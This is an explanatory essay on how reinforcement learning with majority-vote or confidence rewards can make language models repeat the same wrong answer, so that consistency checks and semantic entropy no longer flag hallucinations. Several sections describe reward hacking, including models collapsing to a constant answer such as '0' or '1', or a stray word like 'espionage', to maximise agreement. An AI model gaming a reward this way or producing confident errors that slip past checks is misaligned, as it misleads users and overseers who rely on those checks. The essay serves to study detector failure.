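# How training can weaken self-consistency as a signal of hallucination

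## How disagreement between a model's answers is used to find errors

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. The text is usually fluent but sometimes false, and researchers call a plausible false statement a hallucination. Hallucinations are hard to catch without a trusted reference. A popular type of method that needs no reference is the consistency check, which involves asking the model the same question several times and treating disagreement among its answers as a sign of error.

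*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical article, describes one of these checks as readily usable as a "safety gate" in clinical work. Anyone who relies on such a gate assumes that wrong answers vary and right answers repeat. That is roughly true of particular models at a particular point in their training, but developers keep training them. Further training may correct a wrong answer, but it may also make the model repeat the wrong answer every time, in which case the check would miss the error.

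### Sampling and temperature

At each step a model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(l_i / T) / Σ_m exp(l_m / T)

Here l_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. Software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. A sample is one whole answer produced this way. Two samples for the same question can differ because the draws are random.

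*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes the extremes of the sampling temperature, T. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, so every sample is the same. As T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely and the output becomes noise. Temperatures in between can also change the amount of agreement substantially. Suppose a single token settles the answer, and three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The chance that ten samples all agree rises from under 1% to about 9%, though the model is the same. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature and the number of samples.

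### Why guesses scatter

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two prompts to explain why a model's answers vary when it is guessing. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions the footballer many times puts most of its probability on "footballer" and very little on "carpenter". "John Smith is a" doesn't identify a particular person, so the probability spreads over many continuations and repeated samples are likely to differ.

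In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. They call a birthday an arbitrary fact because nothing else about a person helps to predict it, and there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, trains it to match the statistics of its training text. If the text doesn't include a person's birthday, a model that matches those statistics well spreads the probability over many dates, so its answers differ when it is asked repeatedly.

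Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on errors of this sort. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model (one that has been pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions or preferences) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The bound does not settle whether these errors vary from one answer to the next. Because a base model is trained to match its training text, a falsehood that many documents repeat should get most of the probability, and the model will then repeat it too.

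*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts wrong answers into two kinds by comparing the model's answer at temperature 0 with fifteen more sampled at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer is a self-consistent error if all sixteen answers have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if at least one sample differs in meaning. The classification depends on the number of samples. A model that gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 will give it in all of ten samples 35% of the time, and in all of fifteen samples 21% of the time.

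### From SelfCheckGPT to semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues, checks long answers sentence by sentence. The user generates a main answer at temperature 0 and twenty more at temperature 1, then measures how well the twenty support each sentence of the main answer. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of measuring support. In one, a language model is given each sample and answers yes or no to whether it supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. A high score means the sentence is likely to be made up. They tested the method on 238 encyclopaedia-style passages written by OpenAI's GPT-3, after labelling all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained an inaccuracy, and SelfCheckGPT detected these considerably better than methods that use the model's own token probabilities.

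Short answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and a method that compares strings wrongly counts them as disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) addresses this by measuring entropy over meanings. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. In the paper's illustration, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 when the two Paris answers count as one.

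In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the best-known form of the method, which has three steps.

1. Draw ten samples at temperature 1.
2. Group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. A language model, or a smaller model built to judge implication, makes the comparison.
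3. Let p be the share of the samples in each group, and compute H = −Σ p ln p over the groups.

H is the semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues call the version with simple shares "discrete" semantic entropy. Their main version weights the answers by the model's token probabilities. The two perform about equally well, but the discrete version also works when a company's interface returns only text.

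An invented case shows the arithmetic. Someone asks a model ten times when a certain bridge opened. Six answers amount to 1931, three to 1934 and one to 1929. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had named different years, H would be ln 10, about 2.30, the highest value that ten samples allow. If all ten had said 1931, there would be one group with a share of 1, and H would be 0. Nothing in the formula refers to the year in which the bridge really opened. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, state the consequence directly: semantic entropy is zero whenever all samples form one group, even if they are all wrong. The single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which this happens, therefore mixes solid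 knowledge with fixed error.

The grouping step can raise false alarms by separating answers that agree, or hide real disagreement by merging answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm on a question about the launch of a television service, where the method separated samples that gave the full date from samples that gave only the year. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the same Oxford research group, OATML, describes a wrong merger. The software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in answers to a question about encephalitis, where the difference decides whether the answer is right. The post also estimates that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

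### How well it works, and on which errors

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

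Training can raise this figure as well as lower it. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports 0.82 for semantic entropy on trivia questions with a small instruction-following Llama model from Meta. After each of three kinds of fine-tuning that adjust only a small part of the model, the figure was 0.87 to 0.88 at the same temperature. So training does not always weaken the signal, and its effect depends on the kind of training.

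Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a misconception, makes false statements in pursuit of a reward, or fails systematically at reasoning. They write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". The OATML post's list of cases the method misses begins with models that learned a wrong set of facts or a wrong style of reasoning in training.

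If every wrong answer in a test is self-consistent, each has a semantic entropy of zero, and no right answer can have a lower one. The AUROC for detecting errors then cannot exceed 0.5, and it falls below that if any right answer has an entropy above zero. Tan and colleagues found roughly this result when they tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors alone.

The check's usefulness therefore depends on the mix of errors a model makes. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations were a main category of error in the models they studied, because semantic entropy beat a supervised detector that can in principle spot other kinds. That seems a fair inference for the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct models they used, but it doesn't necessarily hold elsewhere. When Pawar and colleagues ran their tests, the share of hallucinations for which the model's answers all had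 the same meaning ranged from 39% on one question set to 99% on another.

### Where training comes in

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the usual stages of building a model. Pretraining teaches the model only to predict the next token. After this stage, the base model may respond to a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what often comes next in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. Its two main forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a second model to predict the preferences and uses its scores to train the first, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs themselves.

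The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model that went through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Its openness is useful here because outsiders can compare the model with its earlier versions.

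Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Their argument doesn't show whether the guesses will keep varying from one sample to the next, and a consistency check needs that variation to detect errors.

Goodhart's law is one reason to expect that training can weaken self-consistency as a signal of hallucination. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019) in a discussion of how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals. The popular version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,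 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur, so the law describes a tendency that holds only under certain conditions.

In reinforcement learning, the same failure is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the model gets no better at what the reward was meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" scoring model replaced human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

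Training can push a model's samples to agree in three ways. A developer may reward agreement directly, commonly with a majority-vote reward, where the model answers a question many times and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 if it does not. This is attractive because nobody needs to know the right answer. A developer who wants factual accuracy may instead include a detector's consistency score in the reward, which the model can then raise either by answering correctly or by inventing the same thing every time. Preference tuning may also narrow the range of a model's answers as a side effect. Goodhart's law applies directly to the first two, since both make the measure a target. Preference tuning does not target agreement, and a developer who watches only the reward would have no particular reason to notice a change in how much the samples vary.

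### What counts as erosion

A model can become more accurate and harder to check at the same time. In a hypothetical audit of this effect, an auditor asks a model 1,000 questions before and after further training, each time drawing ten samples per question and grading the model's main answer. An answer is consistent if all the samples agree with it.

| Invented audit of 1,000 questions | Before training | After training |
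|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 500 | 750 |
| Right, but samples vary | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong and consistent (self-consistent errors) | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong, and samples vary (inconsistent errors) | 240 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Single-cluster rate | 56% | 87% |
| Error rate among consistent answers | 10.7% | 13.8% |

Training reduces errors from 300 to 200, an improvement on the usual measure, but it makes consistent answers less reliable. Before training, 60 of the 560 consistent answers were wrong (10.7%). Afterwards, 120 of 870 are wrong (13.8%). Erosion is this rise, during training, in the error rate among consistent answers. The AUROC of a check that only flags answers whose samples vary also falls, from 0.76 to 0.67.

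Whether the trained model is worse depends on who uses it. Someone who never runs a consistency check gets 100 fewer errors and should prefer it. For a hospital whose staff review every flagged answer, training reduces the number of answers to review from 440 to 130 but doubles the number of undetected errors from 60 to 120.

A study can't establish erosion by reporting only how often the samples agree, or only what fraction of the errors are self-consistent, because both can rise without erosion. If the self-consistent errors had stayed at 60 while everything else about the consistent answers changed as in the table, the single-cluster rate would still have risen from 56% to 81%, but the error rate among consistent answers would have fallen to 7.4%. With 200 errors in total, the self-consistent share of errors would also have risen from 20% to 30%, but only because training had removed errors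 that weren't self-consistent.

The 60 extra self-consistent errors also can't be traced to their source from the totals alone. They could be questions on which the model used to give varying answers and now repeats the same false one, or questions it used to answer correctly. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking the model's answers to each question through training.

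## Theory: what a reward for agreement does to a model's answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how a majority-vote reward should change a model's answers to a single question in reinforcement learning without known answers. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The paper finds that the reward makes the model's most frequent answer more frequent, whether or not it is right. It calls this sharpening, because probability moves towards answers the model already favoured.

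### How one update changes the odds

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, so that the model doesn't lose other abilities along the way. He and colleagues start from the standard form of this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is a whole response including any reasoning, r is the reward, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities become more different. β sets the weight of the penalty.

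The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The update multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward.

A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the factor takes only two values. It is e^(1/β) for every response that ends in the majority answer and 1 for every other response. The majority answer can have well under half of the samples. If p is the share of the majority answer under the reference model, its share after a full update (one that reaches the exact solution) is

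p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is easier to read as odds, the share of the majority answer divided by the share of everything else:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

A full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and reduces the probabilities of all the other answers by a common factor. This holds whether or not the majority answer is correct.

### An example with a multiplier of 2

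Suppose a model is asked when a small railway closed. It answers 1952 with probability 0.40, and 1949, 1954 and 1961 with probability 0.20 each. If β is about 1.44, the multiplier e^(1/β) is 2. The four answers start in the ratio 2:1:1:1. If each update uses the previously updated model as its reference, successive full updates change the ratio to 4:1:1:1, then 8:1:1:1, and so on.

| Full updates | Share of 1952 | Share of each other year | Semantic entropy (nats) | Chance that ten samples all agree |
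|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 63% |

If the railway closed in 1952, training raised the model's accuracy on this question from 40% to 96%. If it closed in 1954, the numbers in the table are the same, but accuracy fell from 20% to 1.5%. Before training, a consistency check on ten samples would almost certainly have flagged the question. After five updates, there is a 63% chance that all ten samples give 1952, even if that year is wrong.

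A ground-truth reward follows the same formula but multiplies the odds of the correct answer. If that is 1954, its share rises from 0.20 to 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. Disagreement falls here too, but the samples converge on the correct answer. On questions that the model never gets right, every sample scores 0 under this reward, so the update amplifies no answer, the answers keep varying, and the check can still catch them. A majority-vote reward amplifies an answer even on these questions, because the vote always has a winner.

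### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that repeating this process drives the share of the majority answer to 1. Each iteration consists of one majority vote followed by one update. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The majority answer is the same at every iteration.
2. Every update raises its share.

Each update then multiplies the combined share of all other answers by a factor that approaches e^(−1/β), so that share shrinks towards zero. In the example, the factor should approach 0.5. The combined share of the three other years falls from 0.60 to 0.43 in the first update, a factor of 0.71, and by the fifth update the factor is 0.52.

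In the limit, responses that don't end in the majority answer disappear, and the others keep their original proportions relative to one another. The wording and reasoning can therefore stay varied even though the semantic entropy of the answers is zero. The model might still reach 1952 by a dozen different arguments, and someone reading the samples could take them for independent confirmation.

Real updates move only part of the way to the exact solution, and the proof allows for this. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the factor in the example approaches 0.95 instead of 0.5, so the process is slower but reaches the same limit. The second assumption, as stated in the theorem, is too weak, because a share can rise forever and still level off below 1. The proof uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. It also mistakenly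 gives the limiting factor as an upper bound on the shrinkage factor, although every factor in the example is above it. The conclusion still holds, because the factor stays below a fixed value smaller than 1.

He and colleagues tested both assumptions on four maths problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 samples per update. The majority answers started with shares of 7% to 15%. Their shares rose in each of the first ten updates, the majority answer never changed, and after 50 updates the shares were between 98.5% and 99.8%. By these figures, the odds of the majority answer grew by 14% to 18% per update on average, and by 26% to 33% per update between the tenth and the twentieth. The multiplier varied, whereas it would be constant if each update were complete, but the direction and the end point match the theorem.

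The test gives weaker evidence that the majority is stable, because it uses 1,024 samples, which make a vote very accurate, while the main training runs in the same work use eight. He and colleagues write that eight gives reasonable stability, but that seems doubtful for questions like the ones they tested. An answer with a share of 7% is missing from more than half of all sets of eight samples, so it can't win those votes even if it is the model's most probable answer. In the railway example, 1952 wins the first vote of eight only about 58% of the time, with ties broken at random. When another year wins, that year's share rises to 0.33 and the share of 1952 falls to 0.33, so 1952 loses its lead after a single vote.

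The assumption fails most clearly for arbitrary facts such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, eight samples will all differ about 93% of the time, and the tie-breaking rule picks the "majority" answer. Repeated votes on the same question could still eventually settle on one date, because once chance puts a date ahead, later votes favour it. But the theorem doesn't establish this for these scattered guesses, which are the errors that consistency checks catch best.

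### Whether a penalty can stop it

The share in the table keeps rising because He and colleagues use the current model as the reference at each iteration, so every update multiplies odds that the previous update already raised. This is a reasonable way to represent training in small steps, where each update must stay close to the model that produced the samples.

Developers who use a KL penalty commonly keep the original model as the reference throughout training, so the exact solution does not depend on how long training lasts. In the example, the original model's odds of answering 1952 are 0.40 to 0.60. The multiplier doubles those odds, so the share of 1952 answers stops at 0.57. Semantic entropy stops at 1.15 nats, and the chance that ten samples all agree stays below 1%. A penalty of this kind can therefore preserve the disagreement signal, but it also limits accuracy to 57% if 1952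 is the right answer.

The protection from the penalty depends on β. With a fixed reference, the share of 1952 would rise to 0.83 with β at 0.5 and to 0.99 with β at 0.2. Published runs use far smaller weights. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 for most of its experiments. He and colleagues tried 0.005, which delayed the loss of accuracy by only about 40 updates. They attribute the small effect to the reward and the penalty pulling the model in opposite directions, so that training oscillates. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, that the penalty was too weak. A β of 0.005 gives a multiplier of e^200, or roughly 10^87, so any answer with a realistic starting share would rise to essentially 1. The comparison is rough, since software may average the penalty over tokens, which would change its effective weight.

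He and colleagues use no KL penalty in their default runs. The formula then has no finite multiplier, but a simple calculation gives the same direction. Suppose the model had one adjustable score for each possible answer, and softmax turned the scores into probabilities. A small step that increases the expected reward would raise the majority answer's score in proportion to p(1 − p) and lower the score of a rival answer with share q in proportion to p · q. In the railway example, the score of 1952 rises by 0.24 times the step size and the score of each other year falls by 0.08 times the step size. These changes are small when p is close to 0 or 1 and largest in between, which fits the faster growth that He and colleagues measured between the tenth and twentieth updates. They reach zero only when the model always gives the same answer.

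Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reach a matching result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, for a reward of 1 given to the most frequent answer among a model's samples. Their proposition is that gradient ascent drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, and that reward hacking follows if this answer is wrong. As they put it, the training in effect maximises the log-probability of the most likely answer, as though it were the label. However, their objective includes a KL penalty towards the initial model. With a penalty as heavy as the one in the example, the probability would stop at 0.57, so the proposition can hold only if the weight of the penalty is negligible.

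### One answer for every question

So far the model's starting preferences have decided which answers it settles on, but the reward itself does not favour those answers over many others. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the majority-vote objective encourages consistency whether or not the answers are correct, so a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every question. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "0" to every maths problem. All its samples agree, so each receives a reward of 1.

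A quiz of ten questions, each with options A to D, has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. A model that gives the same set every time earns the maximum reward for agreement, whichever set it is. Only one set is entirely correct, and four repeat a single letter throughout. Answering A to every question therefore earns the same reward as answering every question correctly.

A ground-truth reward would separate these cases, since a model that always picks A is rewarded only on the questions where A is right. With the majority-vote reward, Shafayat and colleagues expect the model to settle on a constant answer when that is easier than learning to solve the problems. In their own runs on a difficult set of maths problems, the model came close to doing so.

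The odds formula alone can't explain why a model would collapse to one answer, such as "0", for every question. Under the formula, an answer becomes more likely only if it wins the vote, and "0" would rarely win on a problem where the model almost never says it. Repeated sharpening should move the model toward its initial favourite answer on each question. Both end states earn the full reward and have zero semantic entropy, but the theorem doesn't describe the collapse to a single answer for everything.

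### Semantic entropy as the objective

A developer might reward low semantic entropy directly, hoping that a model with less scattered answers will hallucinate less. The same reasoning applies, because any fixed answer brings semantic entropy down to its minimum of zero. On the railway question, a model that always says 1952, one that always says 1954 and one that always says "I don't know" all get the same reward. At most one of them has learned when the railway closed, and another repeats a guess. The third may be the most honest, but it is useless to someone who wants the date.

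Whether training would make the model always answer "I don't know" depends on how often it gives that answer at the start. Suppose "I don't know" replaces 1961 in the example, so the model gives it in 20% of samples and answers 1952 in 40%. The majority-vote updates then reduce "I don't know" from 20% to 1.5%, and the other two years also become rarer. A user loses two warnings, because the model now rarely contradicts itself or says that it is unsure.

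To use semantic entropy in training, a developer has to turn it into a reward for individual samples. The simplest way is to give every sample the negative of the entropy of the whole set. This has no effect under methods like the one Shafayat and colleagues use, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples for the same question from each sample's reward, because the difference is always zero. One alternative is to reward each sample with the share of samples that have the same meaning. One such method is EMPO, which He and colleagues list under the name semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is the average of −ln p over the samples, where p is the share of samples with the same meaning, so raising the shares of common meanings lowers it.

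Under this reward, a full update multiplies the odds of answer a over answer b by exp((p_a − p_b)/β), where p_a and p_b are the answers' shares. The railway example starts more slowly than with a majority vote. With the same β and a moving reference, the share of 1952 rises from 0.40 to 0.43, 0.48, 0.53, 0.59 and 0.66. The gap between the shares widens with each update, so the multiplier grows, approaching 2 as the model nears full agreement. Again, the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is true.

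He and colleagues argue that this holds for a wider family of rewards. If a reward is higher for responses that the model already finds more probable, training makes those responses more probable, which keeps their reward higher. Their proof sketch assumes that each gradient step moves the odds in the direction of the reward. It does not cover a reward that measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform, because an improbable response can score well on it, but they expect this reward to sharpen the distribution too.

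### What the theory leaves out

These calculations treat each question as though it had its own separate probabilities. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update on one question changes the answers to others.

The theorem covers repeated votes on one question, but the default runs of He and colleagues make one pass through about 17,000 maths problems, so the model votes on each problem only once. The theorem therefore can't by itself explain why answers across the whole set become more uniform over such a run. Most of the change on any given question has to come from updates on other questions.

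Training on one question can improve or worsen a model's answers to others. He and colleagues found cases in which training on problems with wrong answers corrected the model on different problems, which a question-by-question theory rules out. In an extreme run, they sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, kept the majority answers fixed as targets, and trained the model towards them for 1,024 updates. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on three sets of contest problems outside the training set fell to zero. The question-by-question theory predicts no change on those problems.

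## Training runs that reward agreement on problems with checkable answers

Most experiments with majority-vote rewards use maths problems, because a program can check the short final answers. Researchers can hide the correct answers during training and use them for grading afterwards, which lets them measure agreement and accuracy separately. In most of these experiments accuracy rises at first, and in many it later collapses, sometimes until the model gives the same answer to every question. Such a collapse is obvious from the outputs, but a subtler change matters more for error detection. The model settles on one answer to each question, right or wrong, while its test scores hold steady or improve.

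### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Alibaba model with extra training on mathematics. For each update they took 16 problems, sampled 32 solutions to each and applied a majority-vote reward, excluding solutions without a readable answer from the vote. They trained separately on three sets: 17,398 contest-style problems known as DAPO, 12,000 problems from the standard MATH collection, and 919 past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school contest. For comparison, they also trained on each set with a ground-truth reward. They tested on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from AMC, an easier contest.

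On MATH and the AIME papers, the majority-vote reward did about as well as the ground-truth reward. On DAPO, the two gave similar accuracy at first, but accuracy under the majority vote peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while accuracy under the ground-truth reward kept rising slowly. At its peak, the majority-vote run was about twice as accurate as the original model and had about 75% of the ground-truth run's eventual accuracy. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 updates, so the decline began before the model had trained on any problem twice.

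As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model. After 1,200 updates the model wrote a few unrelated words or symbols followed by the answer 1, whatever the question. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. In theory, giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward. A check that compares final answers would find no disagreement, but a person could see from a single response that something was wrong.

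The MATH run also collapsed when Shafayat and colleagues continued it for more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the AIME exams and collapsed on DAPO. The researchers suggest that harder problems make the collapse happen sooner.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the weight of the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. The majority-vote reward matched or beat the ground-truth reward early on, but the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. A long run combining the most stable choices still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is the reward, not the engineering. That is a fair reading of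 these runs, though the tuning used one small model and one set of problems.

They also measured what they call reward accuracy, the rate at which the majority-vote reward matches a reward based on the correct answer. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, always wrongly, and the most common answer appears three times. The majority vote gives 1 to those three answers and 0 to the other five, while a ground-truth reward gives 0 to all eight, so the two rewards match on five answers. If the model later gives the same wrong answer all eight times, they match on none. In the DAPO runs, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy fell, as one would expect if wrong answers were converging.

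He and colleagues treat a model as collapsed when reward accuracy drops below 1%. The reward is wrong only for samples that share a wrong majority answer or are right but outvoted, and the correct outvoted samples can't outnumber the majority. So at collapse, at least about half of all samples repeat a wrong majority answer, and with agreement this high the share is probably close to all of them. Collapse came after 14 to 195 updates in seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, with settings chosen to speed it up. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with a ground-truth reward, so He and colleagues propose the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training.

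### How other self-generated rewards fail

Majority voting was one of five rewards that He and colleagues compared. The other four use the model's token probabilities and fail in different ways.

One of them is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. The model therefore learns to write very short answers. He and colleagues expect that averaging over the length would mostly fix this.

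Two others reward low entropy or high log-probability, averaged over the tokens. A model can improve this average by padding its response with predictable text, so it learns to repeat itself. Anyone reading the outputs would notice either failure.

Self-certainty, the remaining reward, measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Majority answers also stayed correct more often under these two rewards than under the others. They are therefore the better choices for a developer, but their slow decline is harder to notice than a sudden collapse into nonsense.

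### Collapse on science questions

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, extended the comparison to science questions and to Llama models. They trained on 1,024 problems, with a reward based on majority vote, self-certainty or the ground truth. For each model, they kept only problems that it had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so the model could sometimes solve every problem it trained on. Each majority vote used 16 samples, and 8 of them went into the update.

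Under majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra maths training, improved on both maths and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after about 500 updates. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on maths while its reward rose. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

Rahman and colleagues print two responses that Qwen2.5-3B gave to science questions after 846 updates. For a question about preparing a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water, the model correctly calculates that 68.4 g of sucrose is needed, then gives 0 as its final answer. For a question about the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, it derives the correct formula and again answers 0. The researchers report that all the samples agreed on 0 in both cases, and describe the model as giving identical outputs whatever the problem. Two responses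 are too few to show how many science questions ended this way.

These responses are less obviously broken than Shafayat and colleagues' example because their reasoning is coherent and only the last line is wrong. A consistency check on final answers would pass them, but a person who read the reasoning, or a program that compared it with the final answer, would catch the error.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues is closer to the situation an error detector faces. For each model, they took 2,048 problems, sampled 96 responses to each problem in a chosen share of them, and replaced the correct labels on those problems with the model's most common wrong answers. A response earned a reward of 1 if it matched the label, whether or not the label was correct, so the average reward on a falsely labelled problem is the share of samples that give that particular wrong answer. A Llama model's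 reward on maths rose along nearly the same curve at every share of false labels, up to 90%, so the model learned to repeat its most common wrong answers about as easily as it learned the right ones.

### Sharpening while the scores stay good

He et al. studied quiet sharpening most closely, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one problem at a time. They picked 25 random problems from a MATH test set and gave each 100 updates. After every update they recorded whether the model's answer at temperature 0 was right and how confident the model was in it. On 22 problems, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only grew more confident. On two problems a wrong answer became right, and on one a right answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

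This is only indirect evidence about majority voting, because the reward was the average log-probability of the response. The 22 problems include both right and wrong answers, so not all of them are new self-consistent errors. But in at least two, the model started with a wrong answer and became surer of it, which is the pattern that defeats a consistency check.

A second experiment does use a majority vote as the reward. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each DAPO problem, then trained the model on 32 problems whose most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. One or two of the majority votes were correct at a few early updates, but none was after update 100, while the majority-vote reward converged. The same reward approached 1 in an ordinary run on 32 problems. If it did so here too, then for each problem the model ended up giving the same wrong answer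 nearly every time.

Some of these answers may have been close to unanimous before training, since 40% was only the minimum share. But a wrong answer with a 50% share would fill all ten samples in a check only about 0.1% of the time, so the check would almost always have flagged it before training, whereas after training it would pass. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved, so a developer who followed only those scores would have judged the run a success.

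### Agreement and accuracy on the same questions

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a method that Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a majority-vote reward to the test questions themselves and then grades the model on them. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared it with the same training under a ground-truth reward. They graded the models 16 times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with these average percentages correct:

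| Model | Before training | Majority vote (TTRL) | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.6 | 25.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.8 | 7.9 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

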